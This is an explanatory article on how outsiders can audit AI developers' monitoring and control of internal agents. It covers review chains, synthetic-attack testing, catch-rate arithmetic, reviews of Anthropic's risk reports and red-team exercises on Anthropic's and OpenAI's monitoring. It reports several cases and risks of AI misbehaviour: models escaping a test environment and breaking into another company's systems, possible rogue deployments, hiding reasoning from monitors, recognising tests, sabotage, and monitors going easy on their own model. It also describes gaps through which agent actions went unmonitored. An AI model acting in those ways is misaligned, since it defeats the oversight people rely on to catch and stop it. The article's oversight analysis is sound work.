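# Auditing whether AI deployers run the control protocols they claim

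## What AI deployers claim and what it takes to check it

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It writes and runs code, opens files, calls other software and sometimes starts further agents. Companies that build or use agents commonly run them under a control protocol, a set procedure of monitoring, logging, limits and human response meant to keep the system safe even if it misbehaves. Auditing a control protocol means finding out, from outside the company, whether its staff and software follow the procedure as the company describes it. The methods come largely from financial auditing, computer security and industrial inspection, and their use on AI agents is recent. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, made the first on-site assessment of a developer's internal systems in March 2026 (Charnock,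 Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026).

Much of the assurance about AI agents has to come from the control protocols around them, because developers cannot yet show through testing that an agent is trustworthy. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that standard alignment tests, which look for signs that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, recently failed to tell production models from models that researchers had misaligned on purpose. The number of agents has also grown. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had about 30,000 doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026.

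### From a log entry to a halted agent

Anthropic says that it monitors its internal coding agents. Its risk report of February 2026 lists, among other safeguards, automatic offline monitoring of its own staff's use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. (Offline monitoring is review of an agent's actions after the agent has carried them out.) In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which followed a series of security incidents in the summer of 2026, the company adds that offline monitoring now extends to "most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage". For an outsider to take comfort from such statements, all of the following have to hold:

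1. The company logs the activity, that is, it keeps a record of what the agent did.
2. The monitor, usually another AI model, reads that record.
3. When the monitor flags something, the flag survives whatever filtering comes next.
4. A person reviews it.
5. That person can act, for example by stopping the agent or withdrawing its access.
6. The action follows, and soon enough to matter.

Escalation means passing a flagged event to someone with the authority to act on it, but "monitoring" has no such settled meaning. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses it for logging, analysis and enforcement together, while a company may use it for analysis alone. A claim to monitor "most" activity is also ambiguous, because a monitor's coverage, the share of activity it examines, depends on what counts toward the total. A figure for one platform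 leaves out activity elsewhere. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic's assessment of its own coverage includes only its most-used internal platform.

Records can go unexamined for a long time, even when logging works. When Anthropic searched for cases in which its models had reached the internet during security tests, it missed a set of transcripts. According to Anthropic's account of the incidents, staff found the transcripts in August 2026 while assembling material for METR. They contained an incident from January that had been logged but that nobody had reviewed.

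Before a human reviewer sees the transcripts that a monitor flags, software usually summarises them and discards most of them. At Anthropic, people read about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that monitors flag each week, according to figures that Pistillo and colleagues collect. This might be sensible if nearly all the flags are false alarms, but it might also mean that reviewers miss serious events, and the ratio alone is not enough to tell which. Charnock, Williams and colleagues add that Anthropic has not extensively evaluated its summarising and human-review stages, and has sometimes changed filters without measuring how many true cases the new version misses.

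It can be hard to find out whether anyone is responsible for review. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Greg Casar asked whether the company or its testing partner had collected network logs of the test environments, and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them". The office wrote that an earlier reply had not addressed the question. Even when someone reviews a flag promptly, the response may be slow. In one incident at OpenAI, a person was looking at the flag within twenty minutes, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

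The whole chain matters because failures compound. If each of the six conditions held nine times in ten, independently of the others, a harmful action would get a timely response in 0.9⁶ of cases, or about 53 per cent. These numbers are invented, and in practice the conditions do not fail independently. The auditor's job is difficult when one fault disables both a safeguard and the record that would have revealed the fault.

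### Whether a safeguard exists, runs and works

A company that says "We monitor our agents" may mean that the safeguard exists, that it runs all the time on everything it is supposed to cover, or that it catches what it should. Any one of these claims can be true while another is false.

Existence is the easiest to support. A published description, a demonstration or a look at the software will usually do.

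A control can exist without running continuously, as a case from 2026 shows. Anthropic had filters meant to block biological-weapons content, but a setting intended for internal use switched off the blocking in a large body of conversations with outside contractors. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the same setting switched off the logging of flagged traffic, so no reviewer received it. To find out what had happened, the company had to run a model over the raw transcripts. Anyone who inspected the list of flags during that period would have found it empty, as it would also have been if the filters were working and had found nothing to flag.

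Even a monitor that works without faults and reads every transcript may mistake a harmful action for a harmless one, particularly if the agent conceals what it is doing. To measure how often this happens, someone has to run known cases of bad behaviour through the system and count the misses.

Accountants have long drawn a related distinction between the design of a control and its operation. A control, in their sense, is a procedure that keeps error or fraud out of a company's books, such as a rule that a second manager must approve every large payment. Its design is suitable if following it would achieve its purpose, and it operates effectively if it worked as described throughout a period. In the United States, the SOC 2 reports that accountants write about technology suppliers come in two types. A Type 1 report gives an opinion on design at a single date, and a Type 2 report also covers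 operation over a period of months. Under the American standard for audits of listed companies' internal controls, a control fails in operation if the person who performs it lacks the authority or competence to do so effectively. Having that authority and competence is the fifth condition in the list above, and a Type 1 report alone does not show a customer whether it was met in practice.

The distinction carries over to AI monitoring fairly well. In a design review, an auditor would check whether the monitor receives all the relevant activity and whether reviewers have the power to halt an agent. To test operating effectiveness, the auditor would look for evidence that both were true in, say, every week from March to August. However, an experienced auditor can judge the two-manager rule by reading it, but can't learn a monitor's miss rate from its description, because the monitor is a statistical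 instrument. It could run exactly as described for six months, pass a narrow test of operation, and still catch only half of what it should. For an AI monitor, answering the third question therefore requires a separate measurement, which must be repeated because companies continually change their monitoring systems.

### Why internal deployment is the hard case

A deployer is an organisation that puts an AI system to use, whether or not it built the system. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own AI systems inside the company, often before any public release. Definitions of internal deployment differ, which affects what a claim covers. Several earlier works count a system as internally deployed only if the developing organisation alone can use it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead counts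 any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as research, safety testing or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can use it too. The broader definition suits an auditor better because, under the narrower one, a model that edits its successor's training code drops out of scope once the company releases it, even though its work has not changed.

Customers, researchers and journalists can observe how a public AI product behaves and compare that with the company's promises, but they cannot see an agent that works on a developer's private code with the developer's private permissions. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that information about such use reaches outsiders only when companies choose to release it, and that legal duties apply mainly once a system is released externally. They contrast this with medicines, where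 a manufacturer must submit trial protocols and results to the regulator before and during testing. California's SB 53 is a partial exception. It requires developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, though it does not specify what they must disclose about the deployments themselves.

For many products this privacy would be harmless. The LessWrong essay gives the example of a carmaker, which can drive a faulty prototype around its own grounds without endangering pedestrians, but argues that AI development is more like running a laboratory that handles pathogens. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, describes dangers that a safety test just before release would come too late to prevent. Thieves can steal a model as soon as it exists, and employees can misuse it in secret. An agent with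 unintended goals could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's machines while it is still in training or internal use.

Outside testers receive some models before release, often the same ones the company uses internally, but internal agents may have fewer guardrails than the public version and access to production code, safety tests and training infrastructure that the testers' copy lacks. Kwon and Casper add that when a system can call other AI systems, change the code they depend on and launch training runs, no single checkpoint captures the combined risk. Most of what outsiders see of internal AI use comes from incidents that spread beyond the company, as in July 2026, when OpenAI's internal models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

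### When a business buys its agent

When an ordinary business runs an agent bought from a supplier, the evidence is split between the two companies. The supplier typically holds records of the model's inputs and outputs, the model's version, and the results of its own misuse checks. The customer knows which permissions it gave the agent, what the agent changed in the customer's systems, and whether any employee responded to an alarm. Neither set of evidence is enough on its own to reconstruct an event from start to finish.

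Such gaps seem to be common. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites a March 2026 survey by the accounting firm EY and the AIUC-1 Consortium, in which only 38 per cent of organisations monitored AI traffic end to end, across prompts, tool calls and outputs. Even that figure is self-reported. The paper also discusses the lawsuit over Workday's software for screening job applicants, which allegedly rejected people disproportionately by age, race and disability. It concludes that neither party could demonstrate accountability for the system's decisions. This is the paper's judgement, not a court's finding, but it is plausible when responsibility is split.

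When records are divided between a supplier and its customer, an auditor can compare the two sets and look for entries that appear in only one. This cross-check isn't possible in internal deployment, where a single company builds, runs and monitors the agent and keeps every log. But when a company builds on another company's model or system, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that an audit of the downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited that model or system.

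### Audits, assessments and evaluations

People use the terms for outside scrutiny loosely, which can benefit a company that announces that a third party has "evaluated" its AI. Brundage and colleagues offer workable definitions. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that operate them. Assessment is any activity that involves either. An audit is an assessment in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "audit" for work that concentrates on outcomes and "assurance" for the wider exercise that also examines the processes behind them. Because usage varies,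 a reader of any report has to check what the assessors examined, whatever term they use.

The most familiar exercise in AI is model evaluation, in which testers send a model tasks, usually through the same kind of remote connection that customers use, and record its responses. Testers may learn a good deal about what the model can do and how it tends to behave under test, but they learn almost nothing about whether a logging service ran on a given day or whether the engineer on call had the authority to stop a job. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to treat one part of the organisation, such as the model, as representative of the whole.

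Model tests are still relevant to monitoring, because a monitor that relies on reading a model's reasoning is less trustworthy if tests show that the model has become better at hiding it. But one company could run the model under a careful control protocol while another runs it under none, and the model's test scores would be the same.

Evidence about the protocol itself has to come from elsewhere. Companies set out their claims in published documents and sometimes admit limits there. Planting constructed examples of bad behaviour tests whether the monitoring system catches them, and sampled records let an auditor trace real events from the log to the response. Evaluators who work inside the company can question staff and test live systems. An incident investigation can show which steps failed in that incident. Tamper-evident logs make later alterations detectable, but they cannot supply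 an entry that nobody made. If a company declines to hand over its records, legislators, regulators and courts may be able to compel it to.

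## What can be learned from published documents

Outsiders with no access to an AI company can still read what it publishes. A safety framework is a company's policy for identifying, assessing and reducing severe risks from its models. A system card, sometimes called a model card, accompanies a new model and describes its capabilities, limitations and safety test results. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it discusses the dangers of its systems and explains its decisions to keep developing and deploying them. Anthropic says on its transparency page that it publishes these reports every three to six months. Some laws also require companies to post notices about particular uses of AI.

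Companies write or commission all of these documents and largely choose what goes in them. The documents are still useful because outsiders can hold a company to a written promise, and a company that publishes frequently will sometimes contradict itself.

### Scoring the safety frameworks

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, a group of AI companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and twelve have done so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares all twelve using 65 criteria adapted from industries with decades of experience managing serious risks, such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the whole process. The researchers, from the organisation SaferAI, marked each company on each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent. A company got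 0 if its framework did not mention the matter, 50 for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100 only for exemplary treatment. Two other researchers checked the marks for consistency. The team published its reasoning for all 780 marks, with quotations, so readers can check them against the frameworks.

Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33 and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, with 24. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. The median was 18 per cent, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest with 8. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54 per cent. The scores are low partly because the criteria describe what mature industries do, and the researchers expected a young industry to fall short of them.

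Several criteria concern who checks the company's work:

| What the framework should contain | Marks among the twelve companies |
|---|---|
| A dedicated executive risk officer | Anthropic 75%; G42, Cohere and Microsoft 25%; median 0% |
| A role for internal audit | Seven companies 0% |
| Outside verification that security measures are sufficient | Anthropic and OpenAI 25%, the only two with a substantive process |
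| Outside verification that safeguards against misuse are sufficient | OpenAI and G42 25%, both at the company's discretion; Anthropic 10% |
| A commitment not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | All twelve 0% |

Safeguards against loss of control, the category closest to a control protocol, scored lower than safeguards against theft or misuse. The median score for loss of control was 6 per cent, and the companies mostly described research they intended to do.

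All these marks measure what companies promise. A company scores higher for writing "we will" than "we may consider", and higher still for giving details. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with strong internal practices and sparse documents could therefore score below one with a detailed policy and poor follow-through. The marks also do not reflect the quality of the promised measures. A company could earn credit for committing to third-party audits and then hire auditors without the necessary expertise.

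The ranking also depends on which documents count. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent, while AI Lab Watch, another scoring project, gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent. AI Lab Watch looked at a wider range of safety work. Stelling and colleagues scored only frameworks, partly because a system card or research paper may describe something the company did once and then dropped.

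Even a firm promise may contain exceptions. Under the version of Anthropic's framework that the researchers scored, the company could lower its required safeguards if another developer had reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. An outsider who noticed weaker safeguards therefore could not be sure that Anthropic had broken its promise.

Anthropic replaced that version, 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, with version 3 in February 2026, so the highest score in the study belongs to a policy no longer in force. Since December 2025 the company has also had a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with California's SB 53 and other regulation, and it describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Anyone who finds a promise about internal monitoring therefore has to check which document contains it. The difference could matter in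 court, because SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The threat of fines gives companies a reason to keep their promises but may also lead them to promise less.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Readers can learn more from a document if the company will answer questions about it. METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

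The earliest review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined a report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to take misaligned actions that contributed to a later catastrophe. According to the review, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the report, a draft critique by an internal team, sample data from its alignment tests, and internal evidence about the model's capacity for autonomous work. METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm or deny, including that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform in tests and that there was no known reason for its written reasoning to look misleadingly innocent.

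METR could check some of the report independently. It had already measured the length of tasks that Claude models can complete, which bears on Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 was unreliable at long and complex work. It could also compare the public and unredacted versions, and confirmed that Anthropic had marked its deletions accurately and had plausible reasons for them. This check is useful to public readers because a company could otherwise remove an awkward passage and call it a trade secret.

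In its answers to the checklist, Anthropic indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to hide them from a monitor. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The original answer may well have been an honest mistake, but Anthropic probably wouldn't have corrected it if METR hadn't asked.

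METR had to take other claims on trust. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. Anthropic stated that it had received no whistleblower reports of non-compliance related to sabotage risks, and METR's review describes no independent check of this. To test the checklist answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately, but METR had completed only one interview by publication. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is weak evidence, particularly if the employee volunteered.

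The review contains no independent measurement of Anthropic's monitors either. METR asked how the company had checked their accuracy and received some evidence. It considered running the monitors on its own collection of recorded agent behaviour, but decided after talking to Anthropic's researchers that these behaviours were too different from those the monitors were meant to detect. METR recommended that Anthropic test the monitors on models trained to misbehave, or on incidents that people had identified. A company that doesn't look hard for problems can also claim "not finding any concerning incidents", and METR recommended more effort on collecting and documenting incidents to make such claims more convincing.

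METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it had three significant objections to the reasoning. It thought that Opus 4 might pursue bad goals without stating them in its chain of thought, and that it might recognise a test without showing it. Either possibility would weaken the evidence from monitoring and from alignment tests. METR also found that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of certain kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning the training data of future models. The published review lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, down from six and seventeen in an earlier draft, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of them, but outside readers see only the finished exchange. A non-disclosure agreement also allowed Anthropic to inspect the review before publication. METR understood this as a check for confidential information, and reports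 that the company made no changes.

METR's March 2026 review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 again combined public documents and METR's own measurements with material that Anthropic had not published. METR's next review was less favourable. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. The updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The finding concerns the quality of Anthropic's argument more than the size of the danger, since the claim may still be true. According to METR's accompanying post, the review has two versions, one addressing the report as METR received it and the other anticipating changes that METR expected Anthropic to make. In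 October and November 2026, METR followed with reviews of the August report's sections on misalignment and automated research.

### Why a missing notice did not prove a breach

Ordinary businesses that use AI publish far less about it than frontier developers do, unless a law requires them to. One such law, New York City's Local Law 144, has been in force since July 2023 and covers software that scores or ranks people for hiring or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences in outcome by sex and race, post a summary of the results online, and tell candidates about the tool.

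*Null Compliance* (2024) investigated how many employers were doing this in late 2023. For the study, 155 trained Cornell University students searched company websites and recruitment pages as a job-seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The rates were only slightly higher among the 267 employers that had vacancies in the city at the time, of which 14 had posted audits and 12 had posted notices.

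The law applies only if a tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could run identical software and have different duties, depending on how much their recruiters rely on the score. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, and outsiders can't see how recruiters use the score, so the figures don't show that about 95 per cent of employers were breaking the law.

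An employer with no posted audit might therefore use no such tool, have decided that its tool falls outside the law, be unaware of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It might have posted the report somewhere obscure or emailed its notice to candidates. It might also have commissioned an audit, disliked the results and kept them private. Only some of these are breaches. The researchers call this "null compliance" because they could count the employers that visibly complied but could not count those that did not comply. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. Two others supplied audit reports that the students had missed.

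The audits that employers published may be unrepresentative. Under a common rule of thumb in American employment law, a tool is suspect if it selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most favoured group. Of 386 such ratios in the published reports, only nine were below four-fifths. Yet in a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the test. Several auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Outsiders cannot check these interview accounts against the unpublished reports, but the accounts fit employers' incentives, because an unfavourable audit could help a plaintiff in a discrimination suit.

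The city's enforcement agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, also found little in the published audits, though a more careful reading could apparently have found much more. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published an examination of the department's work. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and identified at least 17 potential problems. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting.

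But the department had picked its 32 companies from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that identified employers with posted audits, so it left out employers that had posted nothing, however serious their breaches. Otherwise it relied mainly on complaints, which often didn't reach it. When the Comptroller's staff rang the city's helpline with test complaints, operators misdirected 75 per cent of the calls. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which isn't very reassuring because its methods could easily have missed it.

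*Null Compliance* states that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, whereas the Comptroller's auditors, as Timko and Schmidt report, considered proactive enforcement permissible but rare. The department accepted most of the auditors' recommendations, including interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools, but declined to set up a process for finding breaches that nobody had complained about. Its position may be changing. In November 2026, the law firm WilmerHale described an agency with a larger budget, more staff, and algorithmic decision-making among its early priorities in *Don't Try This In New York City*.

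### Contradictions, changed promises and silence

Outsiders can detect a broken promise most easily when the promise was to publish something. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI, the developer of the Grok models, committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. Anyone could confirm this by looking for the card. A promise to monitor internal agents is harder to check, because a company can stop monitoring them without any public document going missing.

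Comparing versions of a document can also show that a company has changed its promises. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds that were missing from the final version of August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of its hacking ability. That may be why xAI removed them, but the timing alone doesn't establish it. Stelling and colleagues argue that companies should publish a log of changes with reasons, because outsiders otherwise can't easily tell whether a company has sensibly revised a promise or backed away from it.

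Omissions are the hardest part of a published document to interpret, and the difficulty in New York recurs with AI agents. If a developer describes its monitoring of one internal platform and mentions no other, it may have no other platform, it may monitor another but not have written about it, or it may have one that it does not monitor. A rule could reduce this ambiguity by requiring companies with nothing to report to say so. If a New York employer had declared "we use no such tool", a former recruiter could have contradicted it. The equivalent for a developer would be a list of every internal platform on which agents run, with the monitoring on each, including platforms that have none.

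Even a complete and honest list would contain only what the company knew. According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the August report. It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, software that screens for prohibited content, and retroactively worsened its assessment of one category of chemical and biological risk. A gap that long must have opened before the company published its previous risk report in February, but nobody could have learned of it from that report because Anthropic had not yet noticed it.

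## Planted test cases and what they measure

A company may not notice a gap in its own safeguards for months, as happened with Anthropic's classifier. Testers can find such gaps sooner by putting a known bad case through the system and checking what happens to it. The New York Comptroller's staff did this when they called the city's helpline with test complaints. For AI agents, a planted test case is usually a transcript (the written record of an agent's session) written to contain a harmful action, such as sabotage of a safety experiment. Testers put a batch of these through the monitoring system and count how many reach a person who acts on them.

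Planted test cases are useful because the testers know the right answers. In ordinary traffic, nobody can count the harmful actions a monitor missed, because a missed action leaves no flag. If testers plant 100 harmful actions and the monitor flags 60, they know it missed 40.

A score covers only the steps between where the test starts and where it stops. If testers give their transcripts directly to the monitor, they measure only the monitor. To test whether the company logs the activity and whether the log reaches the monitor, they need to stage the harmful action with a real agent on one of the company's working platforms, in conditions where it can do no damage. If they stop counting once the monitor raises a flag, the score leaves out the filtering, the human review and the response.

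### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 study by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, examines how companies evaluate their monitoring of internal agents. Anthropic and OpenAI both use planted test cases, which they call synthetic attacks. As far as GovAI's researchers knew, no other company had published anything about its offline monitoring. They concluded that outsiders cannot judge from the published figures how effective either company's system is overall.

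Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often the flagged attacks get through the later filters to a human reviewer. The omission matters at Anthropic's volume of transcripts. Its monitors flag only one or two in every thousand, as Pistillo and colleagues report, but people read only about one in 2,000 of those flagged. If the filters chose transcripts at random, a flagged synthetic attack would have the same one-in-2,000 chance of reaching a reviewer. The filters presumably do much better than that, since they are meant to keep the serious cases, but the published flag rate doesn't show how much better.

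OpenAI instead reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have independently flagged. GovAI objects that outsiders learn little from this if employees notice only the obvious cases. Suppose that agents produce 100 harmful transcripts, 20 blatant and 80 subtle, and that employees flag ten of the blatant ones. If the monitor flags all 20 blatant transcripts and eight of the subtle ones, it catches 28 per cent of the harmful transcripts but scores perfectly on OpenAI's measure, because it flagged all ten that employees did.

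### How losses multiply

Suppose that a company monitors 90 per cent of its agents' activity. Its monitor flags 80 per cent of the test cases in that activity, 70 per cent of the flags survive filtering, and human reviewers escalate 80 per cent of the cases they see. All these numbers are invented. Starting with 1,000 harmful actions, the system would perform as follows:

| Stage | Rate | Actions remaining | Actions lost |
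|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor examines the activity | 90% | 900 | 100 |
| The monitor flags it | 80% | 720 | 180 |
| The flag survives filtering | 70% | 504 | 216 |
| A reviewer escalates it | 80% | 403 | 101 |

The overall catch rate is the product of the four rates, 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 40 per cent. If the company published only its 80 per cent flag rate, the statement would be true, but a reader who took it for the overall catch rate would think the system catches twice as many cases as it does. The reader could properly conclude only that the system catches at most 80 per cent of such cases.

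The arithmetic also affects where a company should spend its effort. A monitor that flagged every test case it examined would raise the overall rate only to about 50 per cent, while improving the filter so that 90 per cent of flags survived would raise it to about 52 per cent. A company that measured only its flag rate would have no reason to look at the filter.

Multiplying the rates is valid only if the company measures each one on the cases that the previous stage passed on. If it tests its reviewers on a separate set of blatant examples, they will probably score higher than they would on the mixture the filter sends them. Coverage is a share of all activity, whereas the other rates are shares of test cases, so using the 90 per cent figure assumes that harmful actions are equally common in monitored and unmonitored activity. They may well be more common in unmonitored activity, because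 unusual or makeshift setups are harder to monitor and more likely to lack other safeguards.

### What GovAI asks companies to report

GovAI recommends that companies do five things:

1. Report the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment.
2. Report the share of synthetic attacks that the monitoring system sends to human review.
3. Report the share of those attacks that the reviewers then escalate.
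4. Report the time between an attack and its detection.
5. Make sure that the synthetic attacks resemble the attacks a misaligned model might really carry out, because the second and third figures are informative only if they do.

In the invented example, the first three figures would be 90, 56 and 80 per cent, which again multiply to about 40 per cent. The 56 combines the monitor's flag rate with the filter's survival rate. A company could therefore let outsiders calculate the overall result without disclosing whether the monitor or the filter was weaker, which it might reasonably want to keep from attackers. Breaking coverage down by type of deployment would prevent high coverage on a coding platform from masking low coverage on another platform.

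An audit needs to report the time lag separately because offline monitoring reviews actions after they happen. OpenAI has said it sends more serious cases to human review within 30 minutes. That may be soon enough if the agent has inserted a flaw into code nobody has used yet, but far too late if it has sent a file outside the company. If only half of the escalations in the example came in time to prevent harm, the useful catch rate would be about 20 per cent. An average lag could also be misleading, since a system that usually responds in minutes might leave a few cases unreviewed over a weekend.

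GovAI's list omits the number of false alarms, which readers need to interpret the other figures. A monitor that flagged every transcript would catch every planted case it examined, and would be useless because nobody could read everything it flagged. The second figure partly guards against this, because a company with limited staff cannot send everything to human review. But the company could send more to its reviewers during a test. Publishing the number of ordinary transcripts reviewers read in the same period would reveal this.

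The list also doesn't cover what happens after escalation. One run at OpenAI, described earlier, continued for hours after a person began looking at the flag. A company could report excellent figures on all of GovAI's measures even if its agents also kept running that long. A constructed transcript can't test how quickly someone stops an agent, because no agent is running. Testers would need to run a live drill and record when someone halted the agent or withdrew its access.

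Even if the company reported complete figures, its own staff would have written the attacks and counted the results. An outsider who wants more than the company's word has to run tests independently or watch someone else run them.

### Two outside exercises

Outside researchers have red-teamed the monitoring of internal agents at Anthropic and at OpenAI, looking for weaknesses as an adversary would. Each exercise lasted three weeks.

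According to METR, one of its staff members examined a subset of Anthropic's agent-monitoring and security systems. METR published an account on 26 March 2026, which Charnock and colleagues cite as an example of an AI evaluation with sensitive information redacted. The work also informed METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which lists a recent embedded red-teaming exercise among its evidence, along with METR's own model evaluations and information shared by companies. METR judges that agents inside the companies might plausibly have been both able and inclined to start a "rogue deployment", in which agents operate on their own without human knowledge or approval.

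The OpenAI exercise ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026 and became public on 22 October. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrusted AI systems under control, each sent one researcher. The same two organisations separately spent six days at OpenAI that summer investigating the Hugging Face break-in. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a full 61-page internal report, while the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, though they could in some earlier work. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

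Both exercises uncovered previously unknown weaknesses, including some that could have left agents' actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

Red-teaming of this kind may show that a safeguard can fail, but unlike a batch of planted cases, it doesn't estimate how often. A red team that finds nothing may have lacked time or skill. Charnock and colleagues also describe the early outside exercises as limited, with few evaluators, short visits and a narrow range of activity examined. So neither exercise could substitute for the catch rates that GovAI wants.

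The OpenAI exercise did produce an estimate of coverage. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that between about 75 and 94 per cent of OpenAI's internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring, counting only traffic from models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5. OpenAI had earlier said that it monitored 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic. Both figures may be right, because coding is only part of what agents do and the outside estimate applies to a later set of models. Still, by the outside estimate, as much as a quarter of the traffic from the most capable models may have escaped monitoring, which a reader might not have suspected from OpenAI's figure alone. If the other rates in the worked example stayed the same, the overall catch rate would be 34 per cent at 75 per cent coverage and 42 per cent at 94 per cent coverage.

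### Why a good score can mislead

Nobody knows exactly what a careful attack by a misaligned model would look like, so test writers have to guess. METR dropped its idea of testing Anthropic's monitors in 2025 because it lacked suitable cases. The incidents of 2026 have supplied some real examples, but they are biased towards cases that somebody noticed. A test set built from them would tend to leave out the kind of concealment that monitoring is most needed to catch.

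An overall catch rate can hide poor performance on subtle attacks. A system that caught 70 per cent of crude attacks and 10 per cent of subtle ones would score 40 per cent on a test set split evenly between them. If real attacks were mostly subtle, the 10 per cent figure would be closer to the real catch rate. Companies could reduce this problem by reporting results separately for easier and harder cases, and by having outsiders write some of the cases. They could also test monitors on models trained to misbehave, as METR suggests, because the transcripts might be more realistic than anything a person would write.

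Test cases also become less useful once engineers have seen which ones the monitor missed. The engineers will adjust the monitor to catch those cases, and its score on the same set will rise. Some of that improvement may carry over to new attacks, but measuring how much requires a fresh set.

The monitor might also recognise the test. Pistillo and colleagues note that AI models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. They are concerned with agents, but monitors are AI models too, and an artificial-looking transcript might make a monitor more alert than usual. If the monitor and the agent are versions of the same model, the monitor might be lenient towards the agent's real output, and transcripts from another source would not reveal this.

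Human reviewers respond to tests as well. If they know a test is under way this week, they will probably read more closely and escalate doubtful cases they would normally dismiss, so the measured escalation rate will be too high. Frequent drills carry the opposite risk, since a reviewer who has seen a dozen fakes may mistake a real attack for another drill. A company can limit this risk by telling reviewers that a case was a drill only after they have made their decision and passed it on.

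Results go out of date quickly. The evaluators at OpenAI assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked. When the results became public, the version they described was three months old. Charnock and colleagues point out that developers continually fine-tune their models, put them into new workflows and change their tools and permissions, any of which might affect how well monitoring works. The current system could be better or worse than the one the evaluators tested. A published result should therefore include the date and version of the system it applies to, and the conditions that would prompt a new test.

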